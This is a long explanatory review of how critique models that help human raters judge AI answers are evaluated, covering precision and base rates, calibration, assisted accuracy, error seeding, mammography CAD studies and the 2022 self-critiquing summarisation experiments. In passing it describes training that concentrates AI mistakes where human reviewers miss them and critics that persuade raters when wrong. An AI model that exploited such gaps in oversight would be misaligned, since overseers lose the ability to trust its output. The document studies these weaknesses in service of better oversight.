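# Measuring how reliable critique models are when they help people judge AI output

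## What a critique model does and how its mistakes are counted

A critique model, or critic, is an AI model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes out what is wrong with the answer. It is meant to help raters, the people who judge AI answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers use raters' judgements of a model's answers to train it to give answers that raters would score highly. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, the training rewards answers that contain it.

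Raters overlook errors. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers built an AI judge of teaching videos, planted errors in its output and had experts check it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) regards people's limited ability to evaluate model output as a fundamental limit on RLHF. The errors that remain after training may also be the hard ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument doesn't seem specific to research, so it probably holds for other models that developers train on ratings.

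A critic may make up part of the shortfall. It takes the question and the answer as input and outputs text. CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic trained by McAleese and colleagues, attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. Many critics also give a verdict on the whole answer, and some state how confident they are in it.

But a critic is also a model, and it can miss errors, report errors that aren't there, and raise trivial complaints. To measure how often it does so, researchers need ground truth, which is knowledge of whether and where an answer is wrong that doesn't depend on the critic or the rater. They can plant errors and record them, have experts mark natural errors (those a model made by itself), or use questions with an answer key of settled correct answers. A critic that scores well against ground truth still may not make raters more accurate. It also may score worse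 on misleading answers, which are wrong answers that someone wrote, selected or trained a model to produce because they look right.

### Scoring a verdict

The simplest thing to score is the verdict. Suppose that the critic calls each answer flawed or sound, and that the experimenters know which answers are flawed. When the critic flags a flawed answer, that is a hit; when it passes one, a miss. When it flags a sound answer, that is a false alarm. Three ratios follow:

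- recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of flawed answers that the critic flags;
- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of its flags that fall on flawed answers;
- false-alarm rate = false alarms / all sound answers.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), on reviewer models in mathematics, defines them this way, and other work uses the same ratios under varying names.

None of these measures is informative on its own. A critic that flags everything has a recall of 100%, and some models come close to doing so. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check bibliographic references for fabricated entries, and the smaller open-weight ones flagged more than 95% of all entries. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best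 system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The study did not measure false positives, so we can't tell whether the best system distinguishes errors from sound passages or flags nearly everything.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is of limited use because a critic can score fairly well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) scores critics by F1 on a set of answers of which 51.63% are wrong. A critic that flagged every answer in this set would have a precision of about 52%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 68%. Most of the 17 models tested scored lower than that.

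### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of answers that contain an error. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, catching 80% of the flawed ones and flagging 10% of the sound ones.

| Base rate | Flawed answers | Hits | Sound answers | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 500 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 | 67% |
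| 5% | 50 | 40 | 950 | 95 | 30% |

Every row uses the same critic. As flawed answers become rarer, the critic has fewer errors to catch and more sound answers that it could wrongly flag.

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an answer is flawed, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. For this critic, that ratio is 8. At a base rate of 50%, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1. At 5%, the same eightfold increase raises them from 1:19 to 8:19, so a flag is still more likely to be wrong than right.

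Precision depends on how common errors are in the material being checked. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on the base-rate fallacy for this point, and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) for the observation that ROC summaries, which set recall against the false-alarm rate, do not depend on the base rate. This matters in practice because test sets are often close to balanced, and the material that critics check in use may not be. In *HALLMARK*, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the fabricated references and 5.0% of the genuine ones. On the test set, where 54% of entries are fabricated, these rates imply a precision of about 92%. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim, Brendel and Reizinger take as realistic for a conference, precision would be about 16%. Gemini's result was the best among the tools they had not designed alongside the benchmark.

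One can therefore calculate precision for any base rate from the recall and false-alarm rate measured in a test. This assumes that both rates stay the same outside the test, which they may not. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that rewording the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from after the end of its training data. A change of material can lower a critic's precision as much as a change of base rate can, and no formula corrects for a change of material.

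### What to count as one complaint

The scoring so far treats a critique as a single verdict, but a rater reads a list of complaints. For example, a critic might make three complaints about an answer with two known errors. One complaint correctly describes one of the errors, and the other two describe flaws that do not exist. Scoring by verdict counts this as a hit and records no mistake, because the answer is flawed and the critic flagged it. Scoring by complaint gives a precision of one third and a recall of one half. Without the true complaint, the verdict would still be a hit, even though every complaint the rater reads would be false.

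*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calculates precision and recall at the level of individual complaints. It counts the matches between the critic's complaints and a reference list, then divides by the number of complaints made to get precision and by the length of the reference list to get recall.

Scores depend heavily on whether verdicts or complaints are counted. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark 888 model-written proofs and then asked models to judge them. GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across the eleven models was 12.3 points. The paper calls these figures true negative rates because it treats a valid proof as the positive case, but in the terms used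 above they are recall. Another language model compared the reasons with the experts' analysis. Its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

Training a critic on verdicts alone does not reward it for making accurate complaints. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of proofs to predict whether experts had given a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. The main reward was 1 minus the distance between the predicted grade and the true one, so a critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while listing issues that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed issues were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by its score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though this gain may be slightly overstated because the second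 model also scored their quality. The unchanged accuracy in predicting grades seems more telling, because it means a test of verdicts would have shown no improvement.

Counting complaints is difficult, partly because it can be unclear where one ends and the next begins. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They treated each criticism of one aspect of a paper as one unit, and split the human reviews where the reviewers had started a new point.

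Counting mistakes also requires a rule for when two complaints match. If one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to distinguish, the complaints share a target but make different criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human reviewers' points when a match required only the same target, and 46.3% when it required the same criticism. The human points are not ground truth, but matching critiques against planted errors requires the same choice, and a lenient rule could nearly double the recall.

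Nitpicks, complaints that are correct but too minor to matter for the judgement, are harder still to identify consistently. When a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, the two agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was on a three-level scale. Even the 86% overstates how reliable the ratings were, because most of the criticisms were correct and two careless raters would often have agreed by chance. Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. Some of the faulty references in *HALLMARK* cite a real work but get a detail wrong, such as the venue, and whether these count as fabricated affects which checker ranks first.

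Reference lists also have gaps, so strict matching may count a critic's complaint as false when it identifies a real flaw that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which studies an AI checker for published papers, avoids this problem by measuring recall and precision on different sets of papers. For recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the checker reported. For precision, they sampled 60 published papers in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake, and people reviewed every issue it had raised. This review is labour-intensive, and the precision result applies only to papers like those sampled.

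Even with perfect counts, one would still have to decide what makes a critique good. McAleese and colleagues pose a case in which one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another makes two minor, accurate complaints. The second critique has higher complaint-level precision, at 100% against 50%, but a rater who must decide whether to accept the code would surely prefer the first.

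### Confidence: calibration and discrimination

One way to judge a critic's stated confidence is by its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the critic is right. Of the verdicts a well-calibrated critic gives at 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. A common measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the verdicts by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the confidence and the share that are correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

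Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

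*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discriminative power, as when it attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Similarly, a critic that gives 100 verdicts, gets 60 right, and marks each one "60%" has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence scores can't help a rater tell which 40 verdicts to ignore, because the right and wrong verdicts have the same score.

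Another critic is also right 60 times in 100, but it marks 40 verdicts "90%" and the other 60 "40%". It is right on 36 of the first group and 24 of the second, so it is equally accurate and well calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.75, and a rater can rely on the 40 confident verdicts and spend the time on the rest.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite failure in several open models, whose confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions well but was numerically far from their observed accuracy. This failure is easier to correct. Given some cases with known answers, one can map the stated values onto observed accuracy and keep the ranking. No such mapping can make a constant 0.6 separate correct from incorrect predictions, because every prediction has the same value.

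Discrimination is moderate in practice. In the literature that Yona and colleagues review, AUROC for models' confidence in their own factual answers mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withheld its less confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%. This discarded 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. These figures are for answers, not critiques, but a verdict is itself an answer to a yes-or-no question, so a rater who uses only a critic's most confident verdicts also loses some correct ones in exchange for fewer errors.

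### From the critic's accuracy to the rater's

All these scores describe the critic. What matters for training data is assisted accuracy, how often raters judge correctly when they have the critic's help. It splits into two parts:

assisted accuracy = P(critic right) × rater accuracy when it is right + P(critic wrong) × rater accuracy when it is wrong

Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time, and raters judge correctly in 95% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Assisted accuracy is then 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 30% = 88.5%. Now suppose a new critic is right 92% of the time but is more persuasive when it is wrong, so raters judge correctly in only 10% of those cases. Assisted accuracy falls slightly to 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 10% = 88.2%, even though the critic is more accurate. The critic's two extra points of accuracy raise assisted accuracy by 1.3 points, but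 its added persuasiveness lowers it by 1.6. To match their accuracy with the first critic, raters would have to judge correctly in about 14% of the cases where the new critic is wrong.

A more persuasive critic might also raise the 95%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reported a similar effect in experiments with more than 1,500 participants. When an AI system explained its suggestions, people became more accurate where the system was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and the net gain was minimal. Overall accuracy would have hidden both effects, which is the main reason to report the two parts separately.

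It also helps to know how raters do on the same cases without the critic. If they would have judged 60% of the critic's wrong cases correctly alone, but manage only 30% with its help, they are over-relying on it by following it when it is wrong. Raters can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In the ten datasets behind *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI was right 77% of the time, but people whose own judgement conflicted with correct advice took the advice in only 34% of cases. These losses fall in the first part of the formula, which usually has far more weight than the second.

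If "right" in the formula refers only to the verdict, a critic that rejects a flawed answer for an invented reason counts as right. A diligent rater may check that reason, find that it is false, and wrongly conclude that the answer is sound. This mistake lowers accuracy in the cases where the critic was "right", and the drop is hard to explain from the verdicts alone.

A better critic can lead to worse judgements for reasons other than persuasiveness. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a user who can either accept a recommendation or spend effort on solving the task. A less accurate system can be more useful to this user if it gives more correct recommendations that are safe to accept without checking. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can also worsen judgements when it relies largely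 on evidence the person already has. Someone who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts that evidence twice, and a more capable AI supplies more evidence to double-count.

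## Planted faults and machine-assisted readers before language models

Software engineering and radiology faced these problems decades before anyone built a model to critique text. In the 1970s, software engineers planted faults in programs to measure how well testers found them, and then had to ask whether the planted faults resembled real ones. Radiologists began using detection software for mammograms around 2000, and researchers found that the software's accuracy poorly predicted its users' accuracy.

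### Estimating unseen faults from planted ones

In 1971 Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in programs to train and evaluate programmers, much as supervisors put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep operators alert. Harlan Mills of IBM turned planting into a way of estimating how many faults a program contains. An engineer plants S faults without telling the testers where they are. The testers then find s of the planted faults and n native ones, meaning faults that were already there. If planted and native faults are equally easy to find, the testers should have found about the same share of each, so:

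native faults in all = n × S / s

Suppose the engineer plants 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them (75%) along with 30 native faults. If they also found 75% of the native faults, there were 40 to begin with, and 10 are still in the program.

The ratio s / S is the testers' recall on planted faults, and the formula assumes their recall on native faults is the same. Anyone who measures a critic's recall on planted errors and expects the same recall in use makes this assumption too. Someone also has to check a critic's complaints before counting them. If 10 of the 30 supposed native faults were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 40 to about 27.

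Testers cannot tell from the counts alone whether planted and native faults are equally easy to find. Suppose they find 75% of the planted faults but only half of the 60 native ones. They again find 15 planted and 30 native faults, and the formula again gives 40 native faults in total. They therefore think 10 native faults remain, when the actual number is 30.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, stated the assumption and gave reasons to doubt it. The report had little hard data, but described an impression that any debugger would quickly find some errors, while other errors consistently resisted discovery. It argued that if some errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimate in effect covers only the easier ones and is too low.

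The report also describes an alternative that needs no planted faults. Two people debug the same program independently, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate the total number of errors. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 5 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100. The method requires the two searches to be independent. The estimate will be too high if the two people look in different places, because their lists will overlap too little, and too low if both tend to find the easy errors. Two critics built on similar language models would probably find too many of the same errors, which would make the estimate too low.

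Even when the assumption holds, the estimate is rough when testers find few faults. For example, a program might have 80 native and 20 planted faults, of which testers find 25. If 5 of those 25 are planted, the formula gives the correct number of native faults, 80. If 6 are planted, it gives 63, and if 4 are, it gives 105.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind error seeding directly. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard each error was to find by the program's average running time before it failed. Errors of each kind, planted and native, were far from equally hard to find, but the experimenters took the wide range in both as support for treating the two kinds as roughly comparable. Some planted errors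 also interfered with native ones by correcting them.

### Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Mutation testing avoids the interference by putting each fault in a separate copy of the program, called a mutant, as Cameron (2013) explains in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Software usually generates the many mutants by rule, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement. Engineers use the mutants to evaluate a suite of automated tests, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects. Researchers have used these scores to compare testing methods for decades, so they have had good reason to check whether a suite that catches mutants also catches real faults.

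Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults and with faults that engineers had planted by hand. The one program with real faults, written for the European Space Agency, had 38. On average, 5,000 randomly assembled test suites detected 75% of its mutants and 77% of its real faults. In seven smaller programs with hand-planted faults, the detection rate was on average 22 percentage points lower for the planted faults than for the mutants.

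The hand-planted faults were probably harder to find than real ones, partly because the original experimenters discarded many of the easy ones. They had asked for realistic faults, but then dropped the roughly 38% that too many tests caught, along with another 18% that were too hard. Dropping the easy errors from a set planted to test a critic would introduce the same bias, and the critic's recall would look worse than it is on natural errors.

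The most detailed evidence on real faults comes from Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totalling 321,000 lines of code, for changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes. From 1,179 candidates, they kept 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated edits. They also generated 230,000 mutants.

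For each real fault, they compared two versions of the developers' test suite, identical except for one test that exposes the fault. If the suite with the extra test also detected more mutants, the real fault was "coupled" to those mutants. They found such coupling for 73% of the real faults. Some of it only reflects how much of the program the tests run, since a test that reaches new code will tend to catch the mutants there. When the extra test ran new code, the mutation score rose in 94% of comparisons. When it did not, the score rose in 59%, and the test caught only about two additional mutants on average.

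The other 27% of faults matter more for critics. Just and colleagues examined all 95 by hand and judged that better mutation rules could imitate 32 of them. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63, or 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, and the fix was to change or rewrite it. A one-line edit can't easily imitate a wrong approach. The same is probably true of written answers, where changing a figure in a sound argument produces a different kind of error from arguing for the wrong thing throughout. A critic's recall on the first kind may be a poor guide to its recall on the second.

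The sample of real faults has its own bias, because it contains only faults that developers noticed, fixed and could expose with an automated test. Any benchmark that uses natural errors has a similar bias, because experts mark only the errors they can find. A critic would be most useful on the errors they miss.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, with a correlation that was usually moderate or strong. But Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that the earlier analysis had not held suite size constant. Larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they have more tests. In their data from C and Java programs, the correlation became weak once they controlled for size. Mutants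 were still useful as a target, since the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

Comparisons between critics could mislead in the same way if the critics make different numbers of complaints. A critic that complains more will tend to find more planted and natural errors, so recall on the two kinds could correlate across critics even if the planted errors were poor imitations of natural ones. A fair check would compare critics that make similar numbers of complaints.

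Language models have made it easier to plant more realistic faults. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared mutants written by language models with rule-based ones on 851 real Java bugs. The model-written mutants behaved more like the real bugs and achieved a real-bug detection rate of 76%, against 44% for rule-based mutants. However, many more of them did not compile, and the share that left the program's behaviour unchanged was 3.6 percentage points higher. If a mutant that changes nothing were used to test critics, a critic that correctly ignored it would be marked as missing an error, so someone has to verify the errors after planting them.

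Researchers have not settled how realistic mutants are. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still relies on them, but warns that standard mutation rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few algorithmic ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no earlier study had systematically compared mutants with real faults in deep-learning code. Evidence from ordinary Java programs evidently doesn't transfer automatically even to another kind of code, so I would be wary of applying it to prose.

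Mutation research also doesn't show whether planted errors look out of place to a reader, because a test suite only runs the program and checks the result. A critic reads the text, and might catch a planted error because it clashes with the style or the surrounding argument. Planted errors could therefore be easier than natural ones for a critic to catch, even where the two are equally hard for a test suite to detect.

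### Scoring the software and scoring its users

In mammography, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots that may be signs of cancer, and a reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. US regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 readers were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

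Researchers can score the software alone or the readers who use it. The software is credited with finding a cancer if it marks the right place, and a reader is credited if she calls the woman back. Radiologists call both scores "sensitivity" (recall, in the terms used here), but a correct mark that the reader dismisses counts as a hit for the software and a miss for the reader.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports how the software performed alone and how radiologists performed with and without it on the same 120 cases. For 31 of the cases, the test used an earlier mammogram that had been read as negative before a cancer was found. The software alone marked the cancer in 16 of these 31 cases (52%), but it also put marks on 82% of the cases without cancer. Nineteen radiologists found 32.2% of the cancers without the software and 42.1% with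 it, which was still fewer than the software marked alone. Their false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 23.9% when they used it.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer and both changes held in practice, screening 2,000 women with the software would find about one more cancer and call back about 140 more healthy women. This is only a rough guide, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to detect.

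Results from clinics were worse than those from reading tests. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* tested readers on 100 sets of images, 30 of which showed malignant growths. CAD raised the sensitivity of specialist breast radiologists from 81.1% to 84.3% and that of trainees from 75.4% to 78.0%. Fenton and colleagues studied ordinary practice at community facilities in the United States between 1998 and 2002. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, they found that radiologists read less accurately overall with CAD, as measured by the ROC curve. A 2011 study found that CAD led readers to call back more healthy women but did not help them find a larger share of cancers.

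The study of community practice was observational, so facilities that adopted CAD may have differed from the others in ways that affected accuracy. But false prompts were common enough to have an effect. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, 64% of cases had at least one prompt, and readers were more likely to call a woman back when there was a prompt, even among normal cases. This association doesn't prove that the prompts changed the decisions, because prompts may fall on images that look suspicious anyway.

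### When the software misses the cancer

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested what readers do when the software is wrong, which an average over all cases can't show. Their test set had 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had missed 20 of these cancers, either leaving the images unmarked or marking the wrong place. The 20 readers had used the same tool in an earlier trial, where it missed only about a third of the cancers. The experimenters made the new set resemble the earlier ones so that readers would not become suspicious and change how they used the software's marks.

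With the software's output, the readers called back only 52% of the women with cancer, which was unexpectedly low. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the team gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those that the software had missed.

This looks like over-reliance, because readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance about images they would otherwise have questioned. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the second study was not originally planned and used different readers, though they had similar qualifications and experience. It also doesn't measure the average effect of CAD, because the experimenters chose the cases to include many software failures. It does estimate how well people judge when the machine is wrong, which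 is one part of the assisted-accuracy formula and is hard to measure with a test set that has few machine errors.

The earlier trial shows how an average can hide such losses. Fifty readers had judged 180 cases both with and without CAD, and the original analysis found no significant difference in accuracy. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data by the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the 6 most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones. The size of that drop is very uncertain, because it comes from only six people and the researchers drew the group boundaries after seeing the data. Still, it is a reason to report a critique model's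 effect on the strongest raters separately, especially if developers reserve the hardest answers for them.

*The message matters* (2024) summarises several later experiments with similar results. Correct prompts reduced misses, but when prompts were wrong or absent, participants missed more than they did without CAD. The problem persists with newer AI. Radiologists shown incorrect AI results made more false alarms and missed more abnormalities than they did without AI. Warnings can help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance.

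The order of work matters too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants who searched the image before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw both at once, and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers that the software had correctly marked, compared with 6% when the prompts were there from the start. Raters could easily judge an answer before reading the critique, though this would take longer and might make them reluctant to change their minds.

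These results are good reason to test raters as well as critics, but they don't show whether text critics will help or harm. A CAD prompt only marks a place on the image, while a critique makes a claim about the answer, which a rater may be able to check against a source or by running the code. That could make a false alarm easier to dismiss than a false mark on a mammogram, or more convincing. When a critic misses an error, the rater's position is closer to that of a radiologist using CAD, because there is no claim to check.

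## The first critique models and summaries written to mislead, 2018 to 2022

A written critique helps a rater only if checking it is easier than finding the flaw alone. Two proposals from 2018 rest on this premise. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. In their example, one system recommends Bali for a holiday and the other objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the objection and the reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Their central claim was that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated this as an empirical question, which later experiments with human judges investigated.

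Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a series of assistants, each of which helps the user evaluate the next, more capable system. If that system writes research papers, for instance, the assistant might check whether the system ran the experiments correctly. The plan assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They noted that this assumption fails for yes-or-no answers given without an explanation, which are about as hard to check as to produce. They also left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as it helped train the next system.

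### Eight critiques for every summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the premise on prose at OpenAI. The task was topic-based summarisation, which meant writing up to a paragraph about one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web pages. Using examples written by paid raters, they trained a single model to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, and judge whether a critique was helpful. Because the same model wrote and critiqued the summaries, any information it had about a mistake when summarising should also have been available when critiquing.

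In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. There were three kinds of summary for each question:

- a summary by the team's best model, which also wrote the critiques;
- a summary that a rater wrote honestly;
- a summary that the same rater wrote to mislead, with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect.

Raters worked either alone or with the critic's help, which made six conditions. Six raters worked on each question, one per condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

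Writers of the misleading summaries were told to include severe flaws that readers would take a long time to find. They might contradict an obscure part of the passage or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The results were uneven. In one published sample, the writer changed the offences a government ministry is supposed to prevent from those committed by police to those committed by judges. In two others, the writer just put "No answer", although the passage discussed the topic, and the unassisted raters caught both.

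Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques of each summary, with duplicates removed. The critiques were sorted by the model's helpfulness scores, highest first, and raters could see the scores. A rater could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but raters edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. In an earlier trial, raters wrote 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. They spent about six minutes per summary in all three cases.

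### Better judgement or more credulity

In the main experiment, assisted raters wrote about 50% more critiques than unassisted raters. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

These figures are ambiguous. The critiques may have helped raters notice real flaws, or raters may have accepted false complaints because accepting them took one click. The summaries had no answer key, so nobody could tell whether 4.9 or 5.6 was closer to the truth. The largest increases were in minor complaints and complaints about omissions, but this doesn't settle the question because every summary leaves something out.

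Saunders and colleagues resolved much of the ambiguity by having the writer of each misleading summary also describe what was wrong with it. They called these descriptions "intended critiques". The writers later checked whether other raters had found the planted flaw, and judged whether each of the raters' other complaints was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
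|---|---|---|
| Raters found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Assisted raters found the planted flaws more often, by 18 percentage points, and the share of their complaints that were valid hardly changed. If they had only become more credulous, they would have made more complaints without finding more of the planted flaws, and a smaller share of their complaints would have been valid. Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, which is reasonably strong evidence that the critic helped. Even so, assisted raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

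Although the share of valid complaints held steady, the figures imply that invalid complaints also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because raters were making more complaints of every kind. Whether this matters depends on how the complaints are used. A developer who checks each one has more to check, while a rating that falls with every complaint becomes less accurate.

Finding a flaw may do little to change a rating, as the summary about the ministry shows. The unassisted rater pointed out two omissions, missed the error about judges and gave the summary 5 out of 7. The assisted rater adopted the critic's complaint about the error, called it major and also gave 5 out of 7. If training used only the rating, the critic's complaint would have had no effect on it. The complaint may also have been half wrong, since it denied that the ministry deals with offences by its own staff,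 which the honest summary had affirmed. Ratings could also be erratic. In another sample, an assisted rater described a flaw as critical and still gave the summary full marks.

### Sound answers and missed flaws

Intended critiques exist only for summaries known to be wrong. The experiment had no summaries known to be sound, so it couldn't measure how often the critic turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one. Even honest summaries can have flaws, and the raters often found something to object to in them.

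This omission is serious because the critic had to produce a critique even when an answer was perfect. A rater with a flawless summary could have faced eight complaints, all false or trivial, with only low helpfulness scores as a warning. In three of the ten published sets of samples, the unassisted rater found nothing wrong with the honest summary and gave it 7, while the assisted rater adopted a complaint from the critic and gave it 5. These cases aren't typical, because the team sampled only from questions where every assisted rater had used a critique. The complaints may also have been fair. One was that a summary of asynchronous programming didn't explain that waiting tasks free the processor for others, which could be a real omission or a nitpick.

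The averages also combine cases where the critic pointed out the planted flaw with cases where it missed it. These are worth separating because, in the mammography studies, readers using the software did worse than unaided readers on cancers it had missed. Raters who see eight complaints about other things might likewise stop looking. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques each rater saw along with the intended critiques, so other researchers could make this comparison.

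An earlier trial, closer to how developers often collect training data, had weaker results. Raters compared answers, and the team treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as ground truth. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The team dropped this design because it needed much more labelling to show an effect.

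This ground truth was biased against good critics, because if all five unassisted people overlook a flaw, an assisted rater who finds it and changes her preference is marked wrong. So the result doesn't show that the critiques were useless for comparisons. But the positive evidence from 2022 is about finding flaws and doesn't establish that raters became better at choosing between answers.

The task was also fairly easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, which left the critic little room to help, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to harder tasks. Another limitation was that people wrote the misleading summaries. A model trained to mislead might make different errors, a possibility that later studies tested.

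### Answering, detecting and explaining on one scale

A critic can also fail raters by leaving out flaws that it is able to detect. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates good answers from bad ones, and critiques them. These abilities have no common unit, since one produces answers, another verdicts and another text. They put all three on one scale by using each ability to obtain an answer and measuring how good that answer was:

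- **Answering:** take one answer from the model.
- **Detecting:** take two answers to the same question and keep the one that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Explaining:** take two answers, have the model write a critique of each, and have a person rate how valid and severe the critiques are. Keep the answer with the less severe critique.

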